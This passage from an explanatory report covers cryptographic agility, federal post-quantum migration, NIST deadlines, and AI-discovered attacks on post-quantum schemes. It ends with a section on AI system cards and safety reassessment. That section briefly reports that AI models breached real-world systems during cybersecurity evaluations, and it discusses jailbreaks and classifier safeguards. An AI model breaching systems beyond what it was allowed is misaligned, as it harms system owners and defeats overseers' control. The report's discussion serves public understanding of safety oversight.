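A protocol whose specification allows new algorithms can still fail when someone introduces one. A TLS server should ignore any cipher suite it doesn't recognise in a browser's list. But if browsers have sent the same suites for years, a server that drops the connection when it sees an unknown one appears to work. Bortzmeyer (2020), in *RFC 8701*, blames programmers who read the standard carelessly and test their software against only one or two other programs.

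The fault appears when a browser maker adds a new suite and some sites stop loading. By then many servers may have it. A similar fault, in servers that couldn't handle newer versions of TLS, made POODLE possible.

*Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to find these faults early. The standard reserves a set of values that will never stand for a real algorithm or feature, and a browser includes some of them at random in its lists. A correct server ignores them and connects as usual, but a faulty one fails at once, probably soon after its release, when its maker can still fix it easily. The name continues a metaphor from an earlier draft, *Applying GREASE to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2019), which likens unused flexibility to a rusted joint.

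GREASE tests only whether software tolerates unknown values. Engineers have to use the new algorithm to learn whether it works, whether a larger signature fits, and whether a hardware module can produce one. Housley makes the same point about fallback suites, which software needs to run regularly if people are to rely on them in an emergency.

### How ready organisations are

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how 24 major agencies were preparing to replace cryptography that quantum computers could break. Its *Quantum Computing* (2026), published on 6 October, found that none had fully carried out the three practices GAO assessed. The detailed counts below come from MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news report on the audit.

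| Practice | Agencies that had done it fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| List vulnerable systems in order of priority | 1 | 22 | 1 |
| Estimate the cost of replacement | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| Test the new algorithms | 0 | 1 | 23 |

The one agency that got partial credit for testing had researched possible suppliers but hadn't run any of the new algorithms on its own systems. Most agencies' inventories left out some of their most important systems, and some lacked accurate information about algorithms, software or operating systems, according to Biometric Update's *GAO finds US agencies unprepared for quantum threats to digital identity*.

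Eighteen agencies told GAO they lacked the expertise to build an inventory, and 23 had no documented process for keeping one up to date. Only five used automated tools. Officials at 15 agencies said it was too early for such tools, or that they were waiting for the government's cybersecurity agency to recommend some. Waiting is hard to justify for large networks. FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* reports that one department had more than 4 million devices on its unclassified systems.

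The government estimates that moving its priority systems to post-quantum cryptography will cost about $7.1 billion. According to MeriTalk, a significant part of that would go toward replacing old systems that can't support the new algorithms. That part is roughly the cost of having bought systems without crypto-agility, although the agencies admit that their figures are not fully accurate.

The audit ran from February 2024 to September 2025, and GAO then spent a year preparing a public version of a sensitive report, so some agencies may have improved since. The evidence from 2026 is thinner. In May, experts on a panel covered by FedTech's *Agencies Question Security Protocols Amid Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) said many agencies still couldn't confidently identify the cryptography protecting their systems. OMB's June memo gave agencies 120 days to submit a migration plan. According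 to a technology reseller's summary, Carahsoft's *What OMB M-26-15 Means for Federal Migration*, the plan has to explain how agencies compile their inventories and how they will build systems with replaceable algorithms.

Even a complete inventory wouldn't show how long a replacement takes. The security company QuSecure told MeriTalk that changes can take years because many applications and devices come with their own cryptography that must be updated separately. Yaroslav Rosomakho of Zscaler, another security company, proposed measuring readiness by how quickly an organisation can respond when the recommended algorithms change. GAO's three practices don't include such a measurement, and agencies that haven't tried the new algorithms on their own systems have little basis for making one.

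## Replacing RSA and elliptic curves before they are broken

RSA and elliptic-curve schemes protect most web connections, and nobody has published a practical attack on them at the key lengths in common use. NIST has still set an end date for both because a large quantum computer would break them and organisations will need years to replace them. The attack on SHA-1 became practical once computing was cheap enough, but the attack on RSA, known since 1994, needs a machine that no one is known to have built.

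### Why a quantum computer would break both

The attack is Shor's algorithm, named after the American mathematician Peter Shor. It turns factoring into the problem of finding how soon a sequence repeats. To factor 77, for example, start with 12 and keep multiplying by 12, each time keeping only the remainder after division by 77:

12, 67, 34, 23, 45, 1, 12, 67, …

The sequence repeats every six steps. The third number, halfway through the cycle, is 34, and 34² is 1,156, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. So 34² − 1, or 33 × 35, is a multiple of 77. Neither 33 nor 35 is a multiple of 77, so each must contain one of its prime factors. The greatest common divisor of 33 and 77 is 11, and that of 35 and 77 is 7. Some starting numbers fail, such as 10, for which the halfway number is 76, but the attacker can try another.

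For a 2,048-bit key, the cycle is normally far too long for an ordinary computer to find. Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, can hold a combination of many numbers at once, so the machine can calculate many terms of the sequence together. Reading the result then would give only one random term, so Shor's algorithm first applies a transformation that makes most outcomes cancel out. An ordinary computer can work out the cycle's length from those that remain.

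Elliptic-curve keys have a similar weakness. The private key is a number s, and the public key is the point Q = sP, where P is a fixed point on the curve. The value of xP + yQ stays the same if x increases by s and y decreases by 1. A version of Shor's algorithm finds this repetition, which reveals s. The algorithm breaks Diffie–Hellman in the same way.

Longer RSA keys offer little protection against a quantum computer, because doubling the key length makes a simple version of Shor's algorithm take only about eight times as long. The best general quantum attack on hash functions and ciphers such as AES is Grover's algorithm. *NIST PQC The Road Ahead* (Moody, 2023) calls its effect less dramatic, and NIST doesn't plan to replace AES.

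### How large the machine would have to be

Real qubits often make errors. A quantum computer can correct these by spreading each unit of information over many physical qubits, so an attack needs far more qubits than it would if they made no errors.

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million noisy qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. Much of the reduction comes from accepting a longer run, since 20 million qubits for eight hours is 160 million qubit-hours and a million qubits for a week is 168 million. But a machine with fewer qubits is much easier to build, and an attacker who has stored a message can wait a week to read it.

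Both estimates are for machines that no one has built. The estimates fell because methods improved, and they don't show how quickly engineers can build the hardware. OMB wrote in its June 2026 memo that no quantum computer able to break today's public-key cryptography was yet known to exist, but that one might appear in the coming decade.

### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can record a whole TLS connection now, store it until a quantum computer is available, recover the key from the handshake, and read the rest. A strong cipher doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has the key.

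This strategy is called "harvest now, decrypt later". The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (Executive Order 14412, 2026) gives it as a reason for moving federal systems early.

Signatures are usually less urgent, because a forger in 2040 can't go back and log in to a system in 2026. Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2024) note in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, the first draft of NIST's IR 8547, that a login is secure if nobody can break its algorithm at the time.

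The draft makes an exception for devices with fixed signature-checking code, like the water company's old sensors. It says they should require quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they may still be in use when the machine arrives. Mike Ounsworth made a broader objection in Moody's mailing-list thread on the draft, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024). He argued that NIST made encryption look like the only urgent use, although people also rely on old signatures. Many computers, for example, still run signed software from 2008.

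### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem of timing into a simple formula. Let X be the number of years data must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the vulnerable cryptography, and Z the years until a quantum computer can break it. Some data will be exposed too early if

X + Y > Z.

The two periods are added together because an organisation keeps producing vulnerable data until the last day of its migration, and that data then has to stay secret for another X years. The table gives three invented examples, all starting at the end of 2026. At that point, the American deadline is four years away for the most sensitive federal systems and nine years away for the others.

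| Data | Secrecy needed (X) | Migration (Y) | Safe only if no machine arrives before the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid for a contract | 1 year | 4 years | 2031 |
| Product design | 10 years | 4 years | 2040 |
| Medical record | 30 years | 9 years | 2065 |

If the machine arrived at the end of 2036, Z would be 10 and the bids would be safe. Product designs sent between 2027 and 2030 would become readable before their ten years were up, so the company would need to protect new designs immediately. X alone would exceed Z for the medical records. Faster migration would still protect future records, but not those an attacker had already copied.

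Nobody knows Z, so the formula can't give a firm deadline. It does show that an organisation can be late even if the machine is more than a decade away, and that the organisation can mainly control Y.

According to the 2024 draft, a new standard has historically taken 10 to 20 years to reach full use in information systems, because companies have to build the algorithm into products and customers have to buy and install them. NIST published its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024, so a transition of that length would end between 2034 and 2044. This range is rough, but it is close to the 22 years that federal agencies had to move from Triple DES to AES. Browsers dropped SHA-1 faster, but SHA-256 was already well established by then.

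### The American deadlines

NIST released the final version of IR 8547, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, on 27 October 2026 (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The report identifies the standards that are vulnerable to quantum computers and the ones that should replace them. MeriTalk reports that NIST will deprecate the vulnerable public-key algorithms after 2030, which leaves the risk to the data owner, and disallow them after 2035.

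The draft's table for signatures, which the energy standards body NAESB reproduced, deprecated only the weakest approved keys after 2030. But the final version deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026).

| Strength against ordinary computers | 2024 draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bits, such as 2,048-bit RSA | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
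| 128 bits or more, such as 3,072-bit RSA | Disallowed after 2035 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

Under the draft, an agency could have moved from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA and had an algorithm classed as acceptable until 2035. Moving to the longer key no longer earns a better classification. The change also addresses an objection from Mike Gardiner, who wrote in the mailing-list thread on the day the draft appeared that it was odd for an algorithm to count as acceptable a few months before NIST banned it.

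IR 8547 sets the status of algorithms, but other documents decide which government systems must move first:

| Document | Systems | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Memorandum 10 (2022) | Federal systems | As much of the risk as feasible removed by 2035 |
| CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of required algorithms | National security systems | New purchases must comply from 2027, all systems by 2035 |
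| Executive Order 14412 (June 2026) | High-value and high-impact federal systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| OMB memo M-26-15 (June 2026) | The same systems and others with highly sensitive data | The same dates, with remaining systems by 2035 |

Key establishment, the way two parties agree on a secret key, comes a year before signatures in the 2026 documents. This order fits the threat that attackers will record encrypted data now and decrypt it later. OMB also gives priority to systems with data that will still be sensitive in 2030, which is a simple way to account for how long data must stay secret.

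The most sensitive systems can't treat 2030 to 2035 as extra time. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026), NIST intends that period for lower-risk systems that are hard to change. National security systems fall outside OMB's memo and follow the NSA's CNSA 2.0 rules, which require larger keys. iTnews reports that these rules require the highest settings of NIST's lattice-based standards at every level of classification.

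The agencies' migration plans had to match IR 8547, but OMB's 120-day limit for submitting them ended on 22 October, five days before NIST released the final version. Agencies that met the deadline had to work from the draft, which was more lenient.

### Using old and new algorithms together

A hybrid scheme combines an old public-key algorithm with a post-quantum one, so that an attacker has to break both. The usual post-quantum half for key establishment is ML-KEM, a lattice-based standard from 2024. In TLS 1.3, a hybrid exchange works like this:

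1. The browser sends two public values, one for an elliptic-curve exchange and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server answers both, which gives the two sides two shared secrets.
3. Each side joins the secrets together and calculates the encryption keys from the result.

The input to that last calculation is Z ‖ T, where Z is the first secret and T is the second. An attacker who knows only one of them can't calculate the keys. A large quantum computer would reveal the elliptic-curve secret, but ML-KEM would still protect the data. If someone found a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, the elliptic curve would protect the data until someone built a large quantum computer.

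A hybrid signature consists of two signatures on the same document, and the recipient must check both. This is safer than the water company's changeover, when an attacker could succeed by forging either signature.

#### The argument over hybrids

NIST permits hybrids but expects them to be temporary. Moody and colleagues point out in the draft that hybrids complicate software and lead to a second migration, when users remove the older algorithm. OMB calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

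In the mailing-list thread, Gardiner argued that the extra code would bring exploitable bugs for only a few years of benefit. John Mattsson of Ericsson, the Swedish telecoms company, disagreed. He expected his industry to use hybrids everywhere because many early post-quantum programs had serious bugs or leaked information about their keys while running. He also cited the French cybersecurity agency's position that post-quantum algorithms must be part of a hybrid.

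The case for hybrids seems stronger for key establishment, at least for now. The laptop attack would have exposed every recorded conversation protected by SIKE alone, while a hybrid would have kept those conversations secret from attackers without a quantum computer. Gardiner's objection will be stronger once quantum computers can break the elliptic-curve half.

The draft did not make clear whether the ban on elliptic curves applied to hybrids. NIST's Andrew Regenscheid replied in the thread that the ban was not meant to cover hybrids that include an approved post-quantum algorithm. Ivezic reports that the final version confirms that products with hybrid key exchange can pass FIPS 140 validation, which they need for federal use.

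A status change can also break a working design, though this is a smaller problem. At the time of the thread, NIST's rules required the first of a hybrid's two joined secrets to come from an approved method. One proposed TLS hybrid put the ML-KEM secret first, and another put the elliptic-curve secret first. Russ Housley warned that when NIST withdrew approval from the old algorithms, the rule would force software makers to change programs that already worked together. According to the draft, NIST intended to let post-quantum methods supply the first secret, but the order would still matter for hybrids that put the elliptic-curve secret first.

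### Criticism of the schedule

Some critics want earlier American deadlines. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the Department of Energy, cited the risk to recorded data and called 2031 "too late. Way too late." Daniel J. Bernstein had hoped for a much faster timetable for elliptic curves, as long as hybrids were still allowed. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so a smaller quantum computer may be enough to break them.

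Ounsworth noticed that NIST's draft had no provision for bringing the dates forward if quantum computers advanced faster than expected. The draft does allow earlier dates for particular uses such as TLS, and the 2026 executive order showed that the government could shorten the timetable for its most important systems.

Others worry about moving too fast. Mattsson wrote that even the 2035 ban would force companies to deploy the first available post-quantum software before its makers had fixed the bugs. Laurent Leloup of the Global Quantum Threat Alliance called the 2030 deadline a "brutal acceleration" in Infosecurity Magazine, although he mainly blamed organisations that had prepared too little. That deadline comes just over six years after the first standards, whereas NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years. According to The Vanguard USA, NIST itself writes that the deadlines "leave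 little margin".

The new algorithms are also harder to install than a longer RSA key. A public key takes up 64 bytes in a common elliptic-curve signature scheme and 1,312 bytes in the smallest version of ML-DSA (Regenscheid, 2026). Regenscheid warns that the larger keys and signatures may cause significant problems where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation and communication between cars. Ounsworth adds that ML-KEM can't always replace RSA in existing protocols. Some software uses one RSA key both for encryption and to sign its certificate request, which the post-quantum algorithms don't allow. Another participant in the thread warns that some servers and network devices can't properly read the larger first message of a post-quantum TLS connection.

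The full cost remains uncertain. OMB (2024) gave Congress only "rough order of magnitude" estimates for the federal migration.

The two complaints apply mostly to different parts of the work. Delay does the most harm in key establishment, where every recorded connection adds to what an attacker can read later. Some of the quickest improvements are also possible there. The NSA says that updating TLS servers often requires only new settings, according to iTnews, and browsers and cloud providers have already begun to introduce hybrid key exchange. Signatures involve more hardware, certificates and devices that can't be updated, so a rushed change would cost more, and most signatures are not at risk until a quantum computer that can break them exists.

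## When a replacement is itself weakened

Organisations that give up RSA and elliptic curves are moving to newer algorithms, which fewer people have tried to break. Since 2022, researchers have published new attacks on several post-quantum schemes, with very different consequences:

| Scheme | Status at the time | What the attack does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIKE (2022) | NIST candidate | Finds the key in about an hour | Abandoned |
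| HAWK (July 2026) | NIST candidate | Roughly halves the strength in bits | Withdrawn |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA (November 2026) | NIST standards | Beats older quantum attacks only at sizes nobody uses | Still recommended |

### SIKE and HAWK

SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a secret map between two elliptic curves. Its public keys also revealed where the map sends certain points, and in 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used those points to find the map. Shiu (2025), in *NCSC publishes new post-quantum guidance*, counts SIKE among "sudden catastrophic cryptographic failures". SIKE went from no known practical weakness to total failure in one step, whereas MD5 and SHA-1 weakened over many years.

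HAWK's loss was smaller. In May 2026 it was the only lattice-based scheme among nine candidates that NIST advanced to the third round of a contest for new signature schemes, according to The Hacker News (2026). A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A few vectors describe the whole grid, because adding and subtracting them reaches every point. For example, the vectors (7, 3) and (12, 5) generate all points in the plane with whole-number coordinates. Five times the first minus three times the second is (−1, 0), one of the shortest nonzero vectors in the grid. Short vectors are easy to find in two dimensions, but the work of finding them grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

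An attacker has to find a hidden transformation between two lattices to recover a HAWK key. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry would reduce this problem to finding a short vector in a lattice of about half the dimension. They knew of no such symmetry that would affect HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview found one. If an attack on a lattice of dimension d takes 2^(cd) operations, halving d reduces the work to 2^(cd/2), which halves the strength in bits.

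The size of the loss depends on how one counts the work of an attack. Under one model in HAWK's specification, the work of breaking HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for real use, fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108. Under another method in the specification, the work after the attack is about 2^81. HAWK left the contest after the attack, according to the security company Keyfactor. No products used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it.

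### Asymptotic and concrete cost

The third attack is harder to judge because it is faster in one sense and much slower in another. An attack's asymptotic complexity describes how the work grows as the problem gets larger, while its concrete complexity is the work needed at a particular size. An attack whose work grows more slowly will eventually be faster, but possibly only at sizes that nobody uses.

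Suppose an old attack on a problem of size n takes 2^(n/2) operations and a new one takes n^(20 log₂ n), which equals 2^(20 (log₂ n)²). These formulas are invented, but the new one grows in the same general way as the cost of Anthropic's attack.

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
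| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at a size of about 6,400. Below that size, it doesn't reduce a user's security, because the old attack is still faster.

### The November 2026 lattice result

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, based on findings by an internal Claude research model. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both standards use module lattices, which have an algebraic structure that makes the schemes efficient. The new algorithm exploits this structure.

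Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time, leaving out minor factors, as

n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is an expression that grows like some power of k. If k is fixed and n increases, this grows far more slowly than an exponential. But the designers of ML-KEM and ML-DSA fixed n at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing k. ML-KEM-512 has two components and ML-KEM-1024 has four. Choosing a higher level therefore doesn't move a user towards the sizes where the new attack is faster. It makes the attack slower, because k appears in the exponent.

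The review group estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against the smallest versions. Researchers would have to speed it up by a factor of more than 2^872 to reach 2^128. By comparison, the HAWK attack improved on earlier estimates for the small test version by a factor of 2^26. The comparison is only a rough guide, because a new idea can change the formula itself. The group expects improvements soon, and Ethereum researcher Justin Drake said that "history points to large constants melting", The Block reported.

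The result matters mainly as a warning about structured lattices. Daniel J. Bernstein had given a similar warning on the cr.yp.to blog in June 2026. He pointed out that the standard form of Craig Gentry's 2009 encryption system uses the same kind of polynomial structure as ML-KEM and is vulnerable to a fast quantum attack. Gentry's system corresponds to a single component, while ML-KEM has at least two. Bernstein called limiting a security claim to two or more components "yet another narrowing". Anthropic's algorithm also works with more than one component, so that limit now offers less reassurance, at least in theory.

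Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which lack this algebraic pattern, and its other papers strengthened the theory behind them. The review group counted this as meaningful evidence for schemes based on unstructured lattices, though these schemes are less efficient.

#### The separate result from OpenAI

A footnote in the assessment mentions other recent attacks on structured lattices. These need only ordinary computers and build on an OpenAI result about 3-SAT, a logic problem. The task in 3-SAT is to set n variables to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each with at most three variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, holds that this takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. On 26 October OpenAI published an algorithm that it said needs fewer steps than this for every c above zero, once n is large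 enough.

OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. The checked version has a slightly weaker time bound than the paper but still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the researchers who proposed the hypothesis, began reviewing the proof with Ryan Williams of MIT. Williams asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption, and said the company was reasonably sure it broke nothing (Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026)).

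A month later, the review group unreservedly called the result a refutation. It described the resulting lattice attacks only as "slightly subexponential-time", which again refers to how running time grows with problem size. It did not estimate how much computation they would take at deployed sizes, but its advice to keep adopting the standards suggests that its members saw no immediate danger.

### The review group's assessment

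The Cryptography Incident Review Group is a panel of 21 researchers from institutions including MIT and Stanford. Anthropic sent the findings to several of them on 16 November, and the group published its assessment on the same day as the papers. Instead of calling the standards safe or broken, it answered several separate questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What changed? | If n grew, security against quantum computers would rise much more slowly than experts had believed |
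| What did not change? | At deployed sizes, older attacks are still far cheaper, and even those are impractical |
| What should users do now? | Continue migrating, choose the highest security level each application can support, consider hybrids, and make algorithms easy to replace |
| What should standards bodies do? | Standardise more public-key schemes with diverse designs, even less efficient ones |
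| What should AI labs do? | Report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each |

The advice is to continue migrating because a user who delayed would keep relying on RSA or elliptic curves, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. The group also wants hybrids that combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. These differ from the usual pairing of an elliptic curve with ML-KEM, in which the elliptic curve gives no protection against a quantum computer if ML-KEM fails.

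Some of the reviewers have a stake in the conclusion. Vadim Lyubashevsky, for example, works for IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. Others can use the published papers to check the conclusion. The assessment also leaves out what would change the group's advice, such as how little computation an attack would have to require before users should stop adopting ML-KEM.

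The request to AI labs addresses a gap in the evidence. If a lab publishes only its successes, outsiders cannot count its failed attacks or judge how hard it tried. For the July work, Willison (2026) reports 60 hours of model time, with researchers mainly urging Mythos not to give up. Sixty hours without a result would be some evidence that a little-studied scheme is secure, but it would add little to the evidence for RSA, which people have attacked for decades.

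### Government statements

Two days after the papers appeared, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) disclosed in a joint statement that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but did not name the affected systems.

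These discoveries are apparently separate from the lattice papers. A US official said the NSA's warning concerned a different finding (Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). Matthew Prince of Cloudflare wrote that his company had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't yet give all the details (Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*). Outsiders can test the review group's reasoning, but they must take the government's assessment on trust, as they did when the NSA changed its hash function in 1995 without explaining why.

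The NSA's advice was more specific than its explanation. It told operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms, move web connections to TLS 1.3 and identify equipment they can't patch. They should isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Even after the lattice result, the NSA still recommends CNSA 2.0, which includes lattice schemes, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

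Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) kept its timetable after the Anthropic papers, with high-priority systems due to move by 2031 and everything else by 2035. It said a practical attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". According to the Free Press Journal, NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said after the NSA's warning that organisations with sensitive data or critical systems needed to speed up while keeping a measured approach.

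### The scare before publication

Many people had spent the previous week worrying about RSA, but the papers don't concern it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the rumours about RSA to several posts. On 24 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at one or both labs, but didn't know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out. Four days afterwards an app developer repeated a rumour that a lab had cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had heard the same from a few people.

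On 29 November, Anthropic security engineer Steve Weis posted a link to the review group's new website, which set off more speculation. The Tech Portal reported that he then said the group was independent and his post was not an announcement. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, reassured cryptocurrency owners himself and later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Ciaran Martin, formerly of the NCSC, called the labs' silence "a clown show".

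Giving reviewers two weeks with the papers was sensible, since readers then got the findings and an outside assessment together. Once the rumours spread, Anthropic could have said, without revealing the result, that its forthcoming papers did not concern RSA. A general denial might have been harder, because if labs deny every false rumour, their silence about a true one shows that it is true, and AI companies had reported other weaknesses that the government was still keeping confidential.

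### AI-assisted cryptanalysis

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, used his blog, Cryptography Engineering, to discuss the July attacks. He found the HAWK attack worrying because it needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Mythos had applied existing tools more thoroughly than people had, and Green considers AI models especially good at this. They may therefore speed up the discovery of weaknesses that went unnoticed because too few experts had time to look.

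Like Aumasson, he expects public-key schemes to suffer more than ciphers, which designers deliberately make messy and hard to untangle. He thinks too few people have studied even the older public-key schemes, such as RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain. He also thinks the timing is fortunate, because NIST is still choosing new algorithms.

A few results in one year can't establish a new rate of decay, but they make old trends a less reliable guide. On 23 November another paper described how AI-assisted optimisation could make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*. Keeping an attack secret may also give defenders less time than before, because rival labs may soon find it too. Anthropic published its own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis hours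 after OpenAI did, and each company says its model found the key result on 16 October.

#### Checking the results

Green calls verification the new bottleneck. AI models can produce real results, but he finds them much better at producing results that only look real. Anyone can check the HAWK attack by running the program against the test version, but experts have to examine the seven-round AES attack by hand.

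Software such as Lean can check a proof, but people still have to confirm that the proved statement is the one the paper claims. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology gave the same caution about OpenAI's result, although he expected the proof to hold up. Quantum attacks are even harder to test. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits noted that the machines they are designed to run on don't exist yet, Free Press Journal reported.

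A false alarm in August 2026 showed why claimed attacks need to be checked quickly. Daniel R. Simon of Amazon's cloud division claimed in a preliminary paper to have a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which would have undermined several lattice schemes, including ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers share papers before peer review, posted it on 6 August. Three researchers published a refutation on 15 August, and a Lean version is available online. During those nine days, a company planning its migration could not easily tell whether the algorithms it had chosen were still secure.

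## AI safety claims and the expiry rules they already have

AI companies publish many of their safety claims in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. Company policies and a European code of practice now include rules on when developers must reassess these claims.

### Three kinds of claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, contains claims about what the model can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it behaves.

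#### The model lacks a dangerous capability

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets out a threat model for the CB-2 threshold. The attacker might be a programme with millions of dollars and help from recent PhD graduates of top universities. The weapon must be able to cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. The test is whether the model could do work for which the programme, with only the AI models of 2023, would have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

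The evidence is that the model still fails at important parts of the work. Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes that judgement as somewhat uncertain, and the same uncertainty applies to Opus 5.5. This kind of evidence weakens whenever someone gets better results from the same model, for instance with better instructions or tools.

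#### The safeguards resist misuse

Anthropic screens requests and answers with classifiers, separate AI models that look for harmful content. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such safeguards. The Opus 5.5 card reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and rates the model's cyber safeguards about as robust as those of Claude Fable 5.1, the general-use version of Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. With this margin, the classifiers block some harmless requests too, which inconveniences legitimate users, much as extra rounds in a cipher slow down encryption for them.

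This kind of claim also depends on the safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats ran without the filters for eleven months. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had not noticed the problem earlier, and retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons. The rating had apparently been wrong from the start, so even a strict expiry date would not have corrected it.

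#### The model's own behaviour poses little risk

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated the company's assessment that the earlier model Fable 5 posed "very low" alignment risk, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its general estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. The Opus 5.5 card keeps that rating.

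The Mythos 5.1 card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had found evidence that its models breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. As with SHA-1 in 2005, the estimate changed because of new information, though the labels alone don't show by how much.

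### Intervals and triggers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework for deciding when to test models and how to respond to dangerous capabilities. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The table compares the four documents' main rules for reassessing a model.

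| Rules | Regular assessment | Events that call for another |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | A Risk Report every 3–6 months | Public release of a significantly more capable model, or an internal model with significantly greater risks |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Findings with each frontier release | A change in how OpenAI offers a model that makes the old reports inapplicable |
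| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | "Regularly", without a fixed number of months | An exceptional increase in capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every 6 months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk |

#### Anthropic's schedule

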